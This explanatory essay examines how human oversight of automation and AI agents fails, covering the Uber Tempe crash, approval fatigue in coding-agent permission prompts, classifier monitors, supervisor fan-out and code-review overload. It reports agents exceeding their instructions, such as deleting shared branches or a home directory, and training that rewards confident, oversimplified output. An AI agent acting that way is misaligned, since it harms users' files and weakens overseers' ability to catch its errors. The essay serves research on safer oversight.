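Each time the software reclassified the woman, it treated her as a new object and discarded her previous positions, so it never detected that she was crossing the road. It also could not represent a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid hard braking for false alarms and to give the driver time to take over. After that second, the software still did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if that would prevent a crash, and by then braking could only have reduced the impact.

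The driver was streaming a television show on her phone for the whole trip. She told investigators she had been looking at the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed she had not touched it. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to react in time to avoid hitting her.

Uber's choices had made the car heavily dependent on that driver:

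- It had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, because their radar might interfere with Uber's. Simulations by Volvo suggested that these systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radar so that both could run together.
- In the autumn of 2017, it had cut the crew from two people to one so that it could test more cars. A colleague in the next seat would probably have noticed the phone.
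- It had put cameras in the cars, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's. Yet Uber had already caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018.
- It had no safety division and, in NTSB's view, no effective measures against complacency.

The driver had completed the same route 73 times with the software in control. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The timing fits this explanation better than fatigue or declining vigilance. She had been driving for only about 45 minutes and had put the phone in place at the start of the trip, which suggests she had stopped expecting trouble before she set off. Uber required a break only after four and a half hours of driving, but even a break every half hour would probably not have helped.

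The NTSB nevertheless named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a human factors website, objects that this conclusion does not fit the board's own premises. The objection has some force, because the same report says that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. A company that relies on them to do it should expect some to fail. But the driver chose to play a video despite knowing the rule against it, rather than simply letting her mind wander. One can hold her responsible for that and still think Uber was better placed to prevent the death.

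Uber suspended her after the crash and laid her off when it closed its Tempe operation that May. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the court gave her three years' probation.

### Does overseeing AI agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that overseeing agents causes people to lose the abilities they need for oversight.

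A person using an agent has to supervise it while pursuing her own goal. The agent produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than she can read them, so she takes shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Repeated requests for permission cause approval fatigue. She also does less of the work herself, so she gradually loses the expertise she needs to spot mistakes.

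Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that was absent from the plants Bainbridge wrote about. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval. If tired supervisors approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training may favour agents that produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make supervisors even less careful. This hypothesis is plausible, but the paper reports no measurements of such a loop.

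The central claim also conflates two problems. Watching an agent may make a supervisor tired or complacent, but her expertise fades because she no longer does the work. Someone who oversees agents in the morning and programs by hand in the afternoon might keep her skills but still approve the agents' work carelessly, so a remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

### Which remedies have been tested?

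Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty possible remedies and test none of them. The table gives the main ones, with the closest evidence from other kinds of work.

| Remedy | How it would work | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | The supervisor records her own judgment before she sees the agent's | Reduced over-reliance in short decision tasks |
| Planted errors | The employer inserts known mistakes and checks whether she catches them | Changes in a program's reliability kept people checking it in a flight simulation |
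| Breaks | The employer limits how long she supervises at a stretch | Half-hour rests between half-hour watches prevented the decline in Mackworth's clock test |
| Rotation | She moves between tasks, or between working with and without AI | Mixed results from colonoscopy |
| Unaided practice | She regularly does the underlying job without AI | Mixed results from colonoscopy |

The colonoscopy studies are relevant to the last two remedies because doctors in Poland and Japan kept doing some examinations without AI, so in effect they already had rotation and unaided practice. Detection without AI fell in Poland but not in Japan, so regular unaided work may help but does not guarantee that doctors keep their skills. Neither study compared these doctors with others who always used AI, which would test the remedy.

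Planting errors in a machine's work measures oversight as well as encouraging it. Suppose an employer plants 20 mistakes in an agent's work and the supervisor catches 12, or 60%. If she also catches 6 real mistakes, there were probably about 10 real ones, so about 4 got past her. This estimate works only if the planted mistakes are as hard to spot as the real ones. Someone also has to remove the planted mistakes she misses before they do damage.

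Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. Planted errors damage trust less if the employer reveals them afterwards, because the supervisor then doesn't blame the agent. Planting them at a steady rate might not work well, since people in the flight simulation became complacent even with a program that missed seven of the 16 faults in every block. Planting many errors in one hour and few in the next might keep supervisors more alert, though nobody in that experiment planted errors this way.

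Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to track signs of inattention, such as reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. In Tempe, Uber had the cameras to do something similar but hardly used them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data against staff. They also propose that whoever oversees an agent should not benefit when its output is approved. That is difficult for most office workers, who supervise agents to get their own work done.

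### Are the worries overstated?

Mitchell and colleagues respond to three objections, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They rightly reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions. They also cite people's own reports of losing focus and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Both are weak evidence because neither measures how well people catch an agent's mistakes. The objection is reasonable for loss of skill, given the results from Norway and Japan, but less convincing for complacency. In Parasuraman and colleagues' simulation, people using the steady program did not adapt with practice, and the gap between them and the other participants grew.

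Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that explanations are useful only to someone alert enough to read them critically, and that no interface can fix an exhausting workload. The Tempe crash supports their point, since the driver had a clear view of the road and no display would have helped while she was looking at her phone. But the crash also shows that some tools don't depend on the supervisor's attention, since automatic braking might have saved the pedestrian.

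The last objection is that agents will need less oversight as developers get better at aligning them, or making them do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that alignment will remove the need for oversight, and that regulations and safety frameworks require it now. But requiring oversight doesn't show that it works. Their better point is that developers who rely on people's approval to align agents need those people to pay attention.

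A more reliable agent can be safer overall even with a worse supervisor. If an agent makes 100 serious mistakes a year and its supervisor misses 20% of them, 20 get through. If a better agent makes 10 and a complacent supervisor misses 80%, only 8 do. Bainbridge's argument implies that supervisors will miss a larger share of mistakes as machines improve, but not that they will miss more mistakes in total. The total could still be misleading if the 8 are unusual, harmful failures that the developers never thought to train for.

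## Does asking a person to approve each action catch mistakes?

The driver in Tempe had to notice for herself that something was wrong. Many AI agents instead stop before an action and wait for a supervisor to approve it, which puts the supervisor in the loop in the strict sense. She can't overlook the request, because the agent waits until she answers, but she can answer without reading it.

### What the supervisor sees

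A coding agent is a language model wrapped in a program called a harness. The model writes out the next step, such as a command to delete a folder, and the harness carries it out, refuses it or asks the supervisor. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, compared the harnesses of six coding agents. Five come with a list of between 10 and about 150 patterns for sorting commands. The agents also differ in when they ask. Anthropic's Claude Code asked before it changed a file in the user's project, while OpenAI's Codex did not.

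To judge an approval request well, the supervisor has to know what the command will do, whether she asked for that, and whether she can undo it. The prompt usually shows her only the command. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever code that file contains. In another example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex asked for approval to run a line of script that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result. The user could also choose to approve this and skip all future questions about the editing command, even for edits to other files.

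A person may need to know a command's context to judge it, even when the command is easy to read. In one case from Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would have had to notice that the command was not limited to her own computer.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, and judged that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. A few reports involved both. People mostly publish their worst experiences, so we can't tell from these numbers how often approval fails.

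### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that tested whether people catch dangerous commands when asked to approve them. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

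Anthropic gave the same commands to its automatic classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block an agent's action. The testers blocked 143 commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows from that:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
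| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, but would have caught about 16 if the two had made their mistakes independently. Some commands were probably hard for both to identify as harmful. This is discouraging if human reviewers are meant to catch what the software misses, though 6 catches are limited evidence.

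Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person has to approve many actions. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to present the dangerous command, so testers who had already answered many prompts may have differed in other ways, such as by clicking faster throughout. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because testers let through about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

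### How much weight can the result bear?

Anthropic published these figures while announcing that the classifier would replace approval prompts as the default for most subscribers, so it had a strong interest in the outcome. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands. With this many testers, chance would shift the 13.6% by only about two points in either direction.

The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had nothing to lose. A developer whose own database is at risk may check a command more carefully. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated.

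Low stakes can't be the whole explanation, because people did much better in another simulation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had Americans from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through an imaginary day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or deny every action blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

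Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved. The test differed from Anthropic's in other ways too. More than a third of the actions were overreach, which gave participants a reason to stay alert. They had no other work to do and had just answered questions about which kinds of action an assistant should ask about. Not all their approvals were mistakes in the way that approving the deletion of a database would be. For example, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, perhaps because it seemed helpful, while only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling.

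A good reviewer also lets safe actions through. Someone who rejected everything would have scored 100% in Anthropic's experiment but made the agent useless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test of the classifier, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

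A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% can still stop more harmless actions than dangerous ones. If 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous and the classifier catches 89% of them, it will stop about 9 dangerous actions and about 40 harmless ones. These false alarms matter little as long as the agent finds another way to do its job, which Anthropic says it usually does. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the human testers.

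Data from real work show the same pattern as the experiment. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

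The exact gap between people and the classifier is therefore uncertain, but the human rate would have to be several times higher than 13.6% for approving each action to be a dependable safeguard. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is consistent with the experiment, because checking one important change is a different task from answering the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon.

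### Would fewer prompts help?

If reviewers get tired, they might catch more mistakes when asked to approve fewer actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this using a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires. In the model, sending her every action can be less safe than sending her only some of them.

Anthropic's figures show how this could happen. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, with the dangerous ones spread evenly among them. A reviewer who catches 17% of the dangerous ones in the first 50 actions and 5% after that will catch 8% overall. If software instead sends her only 40 actions, including nine-tenths of the dangerous ones, she will catch 17% of those. That is about 15% of all the dangerous actions, which is nearly twice as many as before but still poor.

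Yan's experiment is less encouraging. For a second group of 44 people, an AI model let 8 of the 18 actions through itself and referred the other 10, which included all the overreach. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, so the shorter, better-chosen list did not make them more successful than the people who saw all 18.

A third group of 35 people first set rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each kind, they could tell the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then answered 10.9 prompts on average. When the assistant asked about an overreaching action, they said yes 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. Perhaps setting rules made people feel protected. The groups may also have differed from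 the start, because Yan kept adding people to the third one after random assignment had ended.

Eighteen actions are probably too few to cause much fatigue, so we can't infer much from these results about a long working day. They do show that people don't necessarily judge requests better when they get fewer of them.

Zhong and colleagues prefer not to ask users to approve actions they can reverse. Their file system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, and lists the files that changed. It asks before sensitive access, such as reading a private key, because nobody can undo a leak. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents used the list to spot and reverse the damage. In the other 3, the user would still have had to notice the damage in her final review.

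### Single commands and whole plans

Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. These rates alone don't establish that human judgement is most useful for reviewing plans.

The gap between the rejection rates for commands and plans shows that these users don't approve everything out of habit, but a rejection rate doesn't measure how many mistakes people catch. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would reject very few. A plan has many parts that someone might dislike, and rejecting it may just mean asking for a revision. Anthropic didn't test whether users would find dangerous steps hidden in plans.

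Developers' reasons for stepping in are better evidence for plans. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the user asked for (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because of a risky command. Many of the misunderstandings and poor approaches would show up in a plan, as in the earlier failing-test example.

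For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers focused on agreeing a plan beforehand and reviewing the code afterwards, and rarely watched the agent at work. They mostly gave agents small tasks, so not watching was less risky than it would be with an agent that works for hours.

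These developers also tended to assume that the agent had done what the plan said, which is dangerous. Something else has to catch a mistaken step, such as a command that names the wrong folder, and a classifier seems better suited to that than a person because it doesn't tire.

### Do experienced users watch more closely, or less?

Many users no longer approve each action. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A company may believe that its programmers approve every command when their settings let most commands run automatically.

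Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users were more likely to let an agent act without approving each action. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had completed around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of the agent's work), compared with 5% for new users.

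Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs correcting. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* also describes the shift as deliberate rather than reckless. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, pointing out that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often.

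The rise in interruptions from 5% of turns among new users to 9% among experienced users is weak evidence that experienced users watch more closely. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing one, but someone who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt, so interruptions would probably rise even if both paid equal attention. Turns may also get longer as people set harder tasks. If a new user's turn contains 10 actions and an experienced user's contains 20, the new user interrupts about once in 200 actions and the experienced user about once in 222.

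Interruption counts also include only the problems that users noticed. A complacent user and a user with a flawless agent would both rarely interrupt. The two readings may both be true of the same person, who pays close attention to the direction of the work but very little to the commands. Researchers would need to know how many harmful actions each group let through to decide between the readings.

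### What developers say about their own habits

Developers say they are more careful than Anthropic's testers turned out to be. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

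The surveys and the experiment involved different people, so their results don't contradict each other outright. But people tend to overrate their own diligence, and someone can read a command carefully without recognising what it will do.

About 77% of the developers in this survey said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to ration attention if the danger is visible in the request. It fails with a command like "python3 setup.py", which is familiar but doesn't show what the script will do.

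Developers who review an agent's code carefully also do not seem to be much more careful about its actions. Wu and colleagues asked how often developers approved seven types of action without close review, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type this way, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code cannot replace reviewing the actions, because a command that uploads a password file may not appear in the finished program. Only 20% of developers kept or audited a log of what their agents did.

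Warnings may not help much either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about accidents is unlikely to make people careless. Some other difference, such as working on projects where agents ask for more, could lead developers both to know of problems and to review actions less closely. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven types of action.

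These figures come from volunteers describing themselves, and Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because people finished too quickly to have answered properly. Logs of real approvals would be better evidence.

### Testing an approval step

An employer can find out whether its own approval step works. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose that banks classify an agent by how people respond to its requests, whatever the settings say. If the log shows that staff approve reflexively, the bank should treat the agent as one that carries out whole tasks by itself. The measures they suggest each have a weakness:

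| Measure | Sign of trouble | Why a good result is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | The supervisor approves most of them | They may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Time to approve | She approves a long script in a second | She may have been away from her desk |
| Rejections and edits | She never makes any | She may reject the wrong actions |
| Stated consequence | The prompt doesn't name what the action will affect | She may not read it |

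Planting errors comes closest to measuring how well people catch mistakes, but it takes many errors to get a precise estimate. The supervisor in the earlier example, who caught 12 out of 20, could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%. Estimating that rate to within ten percentage points either way takes around 100 planted errors. Planting that many for one person would be impractical, so an employer would have to pool results across a team. The employer should also include some unusual but harmless requests to measure how often people reject them.

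Rejection rates can mislead for the same reason as agreement rates. A supervisor who rejects 30 of 1,000 requests may have stopped ten dangerous actions or none, and nobody can tell which unless errors were planted among the requests.

Yan's experiment offers a rough yardstick for judging approval times. People asked to approve each action spent about 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or eight seconds each, and still missed 40% of the overreach, even though the prompts were in plain language. A log of one-second approvals of shell scripts would therefore be hard to defend.

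An employer could test whether stating an action's consequence helps people catch mistakes. It could show half its staff the bare command and the other half a description of the effect, such as "permanently deletes 214 customer records", and plant the same errors in what each group reviews. Neither Anthropic nor Yan made this comparison.

The description would have to come from software that can determine the command's effect, not from the agent. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's entire home directory, because "~" is command-line shorthand for that directory. If asked to describe the command beforehand, the agent would presumably have said that it would delete one file.

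## How many machines can one person supervise?

A person who supervises one agent carefully may be unable to do the same for ten. Robotics researchers faced this problem long before office workers did, and they worked out a formula for how many machines one person can handle.

### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Neglect time is how long a machine works acceptably without attention. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used it as a measure of a robot's autonomy. Interaction time is how long the supervisor then needs to get the machine working acceptably again. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, gave that name to the number of robots one person can operate at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, write the formula as

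fan-out = *NT*/*IT* + 1,

where *NT* is neglect time and *IT* is interaction time.

Suppose a seabed vehicle works alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help. The formula gives 10/2 + 1, or six vehicles. After helping the first, the supervisor has 10 minutes to help the other five for 2 minutes each, and she gets back to the first just as it needs her again. This schedule works only if she takes no breaks and no two vehicles need help at once.

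Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Each vehicle takes up 2 minutes in every 12, so six vehicles keep the supervisor busy all the time, five keep her busy 83% of the time, and four 67%. Staying under 70% therefore lowers the limit from six vehicles to four.

Cummings and Mitchell also add the time a machine spends waiting for help (*WT*), which changes the formula to *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1. If each vehicle waits one minute on average, the result is 10/3 + 1, or 4.3. Four vehicles satisfy both limits. With the extra minute, the supervisor is busy for 8 minutes in every 13, or 62% of the time.

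### When several machines need help at once

The waiting time depends on the number of machines, so a designer can't assume it will be one minute. The table uses a standard queueing model in which neglect and interaction times vary at random but still average 10 minutes and 2 minutes, respectively.

| Vehicles | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 1.3 minutes |
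| 5 | 72% | 2.0 minutes |
| 6 | 81% | 2.8 minutes |
| 8 | 93% | 5.2 minutes |

Doubling the number of vehicles quadruples the wait. Even this table assumes that the vehicles run into trouble independently. If a strong current pushes all six off course together, the last one waits ten minutes while the supervisor helps the other five, a delay that can't be predicted from an average neglect time. Machines that share software, maps or a network connection are especially likely to fail together.

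In Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment, most of the waiting happened because supervisors hadn't noticed that a drone needed help. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew their routes by themselves, and the supervisor changed the plans when something unexpected happened. A drone that needed help waited 35 seconds on average if the supervisor was dealing with another drone, and 264 seconds if the supervisor was free but hadn't noticed the problem.

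Including the waits reduced the predicted number of drones by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The reduction was 36% for the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired unless the supervisor objected within 30 seconds. People struggled most with a version that predicted busy periods and suggested schedule changes, because they became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is weak. But if unnoticed problems cause most of the waiting elsewhere too, showing supervisors which machine needs attention could help more than speeding up their decisions.

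Neglect time also depends on what the supervisor believes. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between how long a robot can work alone and how long a person thinks it can. In the study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people managed. Under the paper's own model, fan-out falls further below its upper limit as the gap between belief and ability grows. For example, if a vehicle can work alone for ten minutes but its supervisor checks it after four, and each check takes two minutes, she can handle 4/2 + 1 = 3 vehicles instead of six. Poorly calibrated trust therefore reduces productivity as well as safety.

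### From four drones to a hundred robots

Cummings and Mitchell list earlier simulations in which one person controlled up to 12 aircraft or eight ground vehicles. DARPA, the US military's research agency, later held field exercises at US Army urban training sites under its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one commander ran missions with a swarm of 100 ground and aerial robots in the final exercise.

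Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload with an algorithm that combines five components. The estimate frequently crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander completed the missions, often in difficult conditions. Commanders also reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes, according to The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*.

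The Engineer describes a virtual reality interface in which the commander selects a "play" for the swarm and makes minor adjustments to it, rather than dealing with the robots one at a time. If 100 robots are carrying out five plays, the commander is supervising something closer to five things than 100.

"One person" can also be misleading. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which divided the human work into five roles. Its commander planned the mission but left direct command of the swarm to an operator. The team also had an engineer responsible for the swarm's health, a field operations officer and field support staff.

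A swarm can lose several robots and still complete its mission, so mission completion is a lenient test of supervision. This matters for civilian uses such as delivery drones, which Adams gives in Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* as a case where one person would need to be responsible for many machines. But each delivery drone has its own route and parcel, so a single play could not direct them all, and customers would not accept the loss of a few.

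The number of machines can also change during a shift. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and people had to name its colour and rate their workload. When the swarm had just shrunk by two drones, they tended to rate their workload at least as high as when its size had not changed. After a small increase, they tended to rate it the same or lower. Changes of eight or more drones removed this pattern, but large increases made people less accurate.

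The effects were modest, and software could easily detect a missing drone. But if the effects carry over to real work, taking two machines away from an overloaded supervisor may help her less at first than her employer expects. Hunt and colleagues also argue that there is no universal limit on swarm size, because the limit depends on the task, the interface and the robots' behaviour.

### How many driverless cars does each remote assistant serve?

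In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 driverless cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per assistant. According to Human Progress, China long required roughly one remote operator for every three cars, though it has since loosened the rule.

When a Waymo car's software has low confidence about a situation, it sends a request to a pool of assistants, and whoever is free answers it, so no assistant watches 43 cars. If the whole fleet were on the road and the assistants stayed below the 70% ceiling, each car could use about one minute of an assistant's time per hour.

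In letters to US Senator Edward Markey, Aurora (2026) and six other companies, including Waymo, explained what their assistants may do. Four of them show the range:

| Company | What assistants can do | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer the car's questions and suggest a path round an obstacle | No, but specialists can prompt a stopped car to leave a traffic lane at 2 mph |
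| Tesla | Advise the car, change its path and move it short distances | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information and advice | No |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | No |

Waymo had never used its 2 mph function outside training. It also told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an assistant answers.

These high ratios are possible because a car can usually wait safely for help. Aurora designed its trucks to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if nobody responds. A long queue of requests then causes delays but should not cause a crash, provided the vehicle can detect that it needs help and find somewhere to stop.

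Simultaneous requests are still a problem. Suppose a power cut turns off a city's traffic lights and 700 cars ask for help at once. With 70 assistants and 30 seconds per request, the last cars wait four and a half minutes, perhaps while blocking a junction. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and can bring in more or reduce the number of robotaxis in service. This should work well on a busy evening but less well in a sudden power cut, when the cars are already on the road.

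Outsiders can't calculate the assistants' actual workload. All seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Waymo published its staff and fleet totals but treats its operating ratios as confidential.

The companies also assured Markey that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. His office doubts this because the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence played a part. A heavy workload is another possible cause, but the finding does not establish any of the three.

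### Reviewing what AI agents produce

A driverless car alerts a human assistant when its confidence is low, so the assistant doesn't review most of its actions. Someone who reviews an AI agent's work also has to find mistakes the agent did not flag, and she has more to check as the agent produces more.

Suppose an agent takes 20 actions a minute and a reviewer can check four. After ten minutes, the agent has taken 200 actions and she has checked 40, so she needs another 40 minutes to check the remaining 160 even if the agent stops. If it keeps going, she will never catch up. Checking everything would take five reviewers who never pause, or eight who are busy no more than 70% of the time.

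Running several agents at once makes this worse. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for Australia's industry department, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as one concern.

Agents that work for longer do not automatically let one person supervise more of them. If an agent works for 30 minutes and its output takes 10 minutes to review, the fan-out is four. It is still four if a newer agent works for five hours but its output takes 100 minutes to review. Fan-out rises only if review time grows more slowly than working time.

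### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

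The company reached its target after ten months, but review changed too:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total had also grown, about nine times as many changes went without human review.

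The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without a comment. This looks like a limit on how much careful review people could do. Reviewers probably didn't have time to read twice as much with the same care, although a silent approval can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

Even so, the share of changes that developers reversed fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that human review still worked. Developers reverse a change only after someone notices a fault and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it, and people who read less of the code may notice fewer faults. If the AI reviewers caught the worst mistakes, the share could also stay flat even if the human reviewers caught nothing.

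He and colleagues also found no sign of extra repairs in the two weeks after an AI-written change. They warn that both measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. A company could measure review itself by planting errors or having experts re-examine a random sample of approved changes.

Review has become less thorough elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes made with AI and 46% for the others. The fall to 46% suggests that overloaded reviewers also give less attention to code that people wrote themselves, though some of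 those changes probably involved AI that left no trace.

### Can sending a reviewer more cases lower safety?

When people can't review everything carefully, someone has to decide what to send them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (June 2026) models a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. In the model, the reviewer catches every dangerous action until she has done a set number of reviews. Each further review lowers her chance of catching one by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. If she starts to tire after 25 reviews, she reaches the minimum at the 65th.

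The model combines this reviewer with software that scores 125 deliberately difficult agent actions for risk and sends her the ones above a threshold.

| Reviews before she tires | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if she gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

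In every row, sending everything is less safe than holding some actions back. This result comes from a model, not a study of people, and depends on the assumed rate of fatigue. Real reviewers may tire faster, slower or in a different pattern. The assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything is also far too generous, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most dangerous commands even early in a session.

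Whether the result applies to a real team depends on how much the extra cases distract the reviewer. Suppose the software can send her a short list that contains nine of ten dangerous actions, or a full list that contains all ten. If she catches 50% of the dangerous actions on the short list, she has to catch at least 45% of those on the full list to catch as many.

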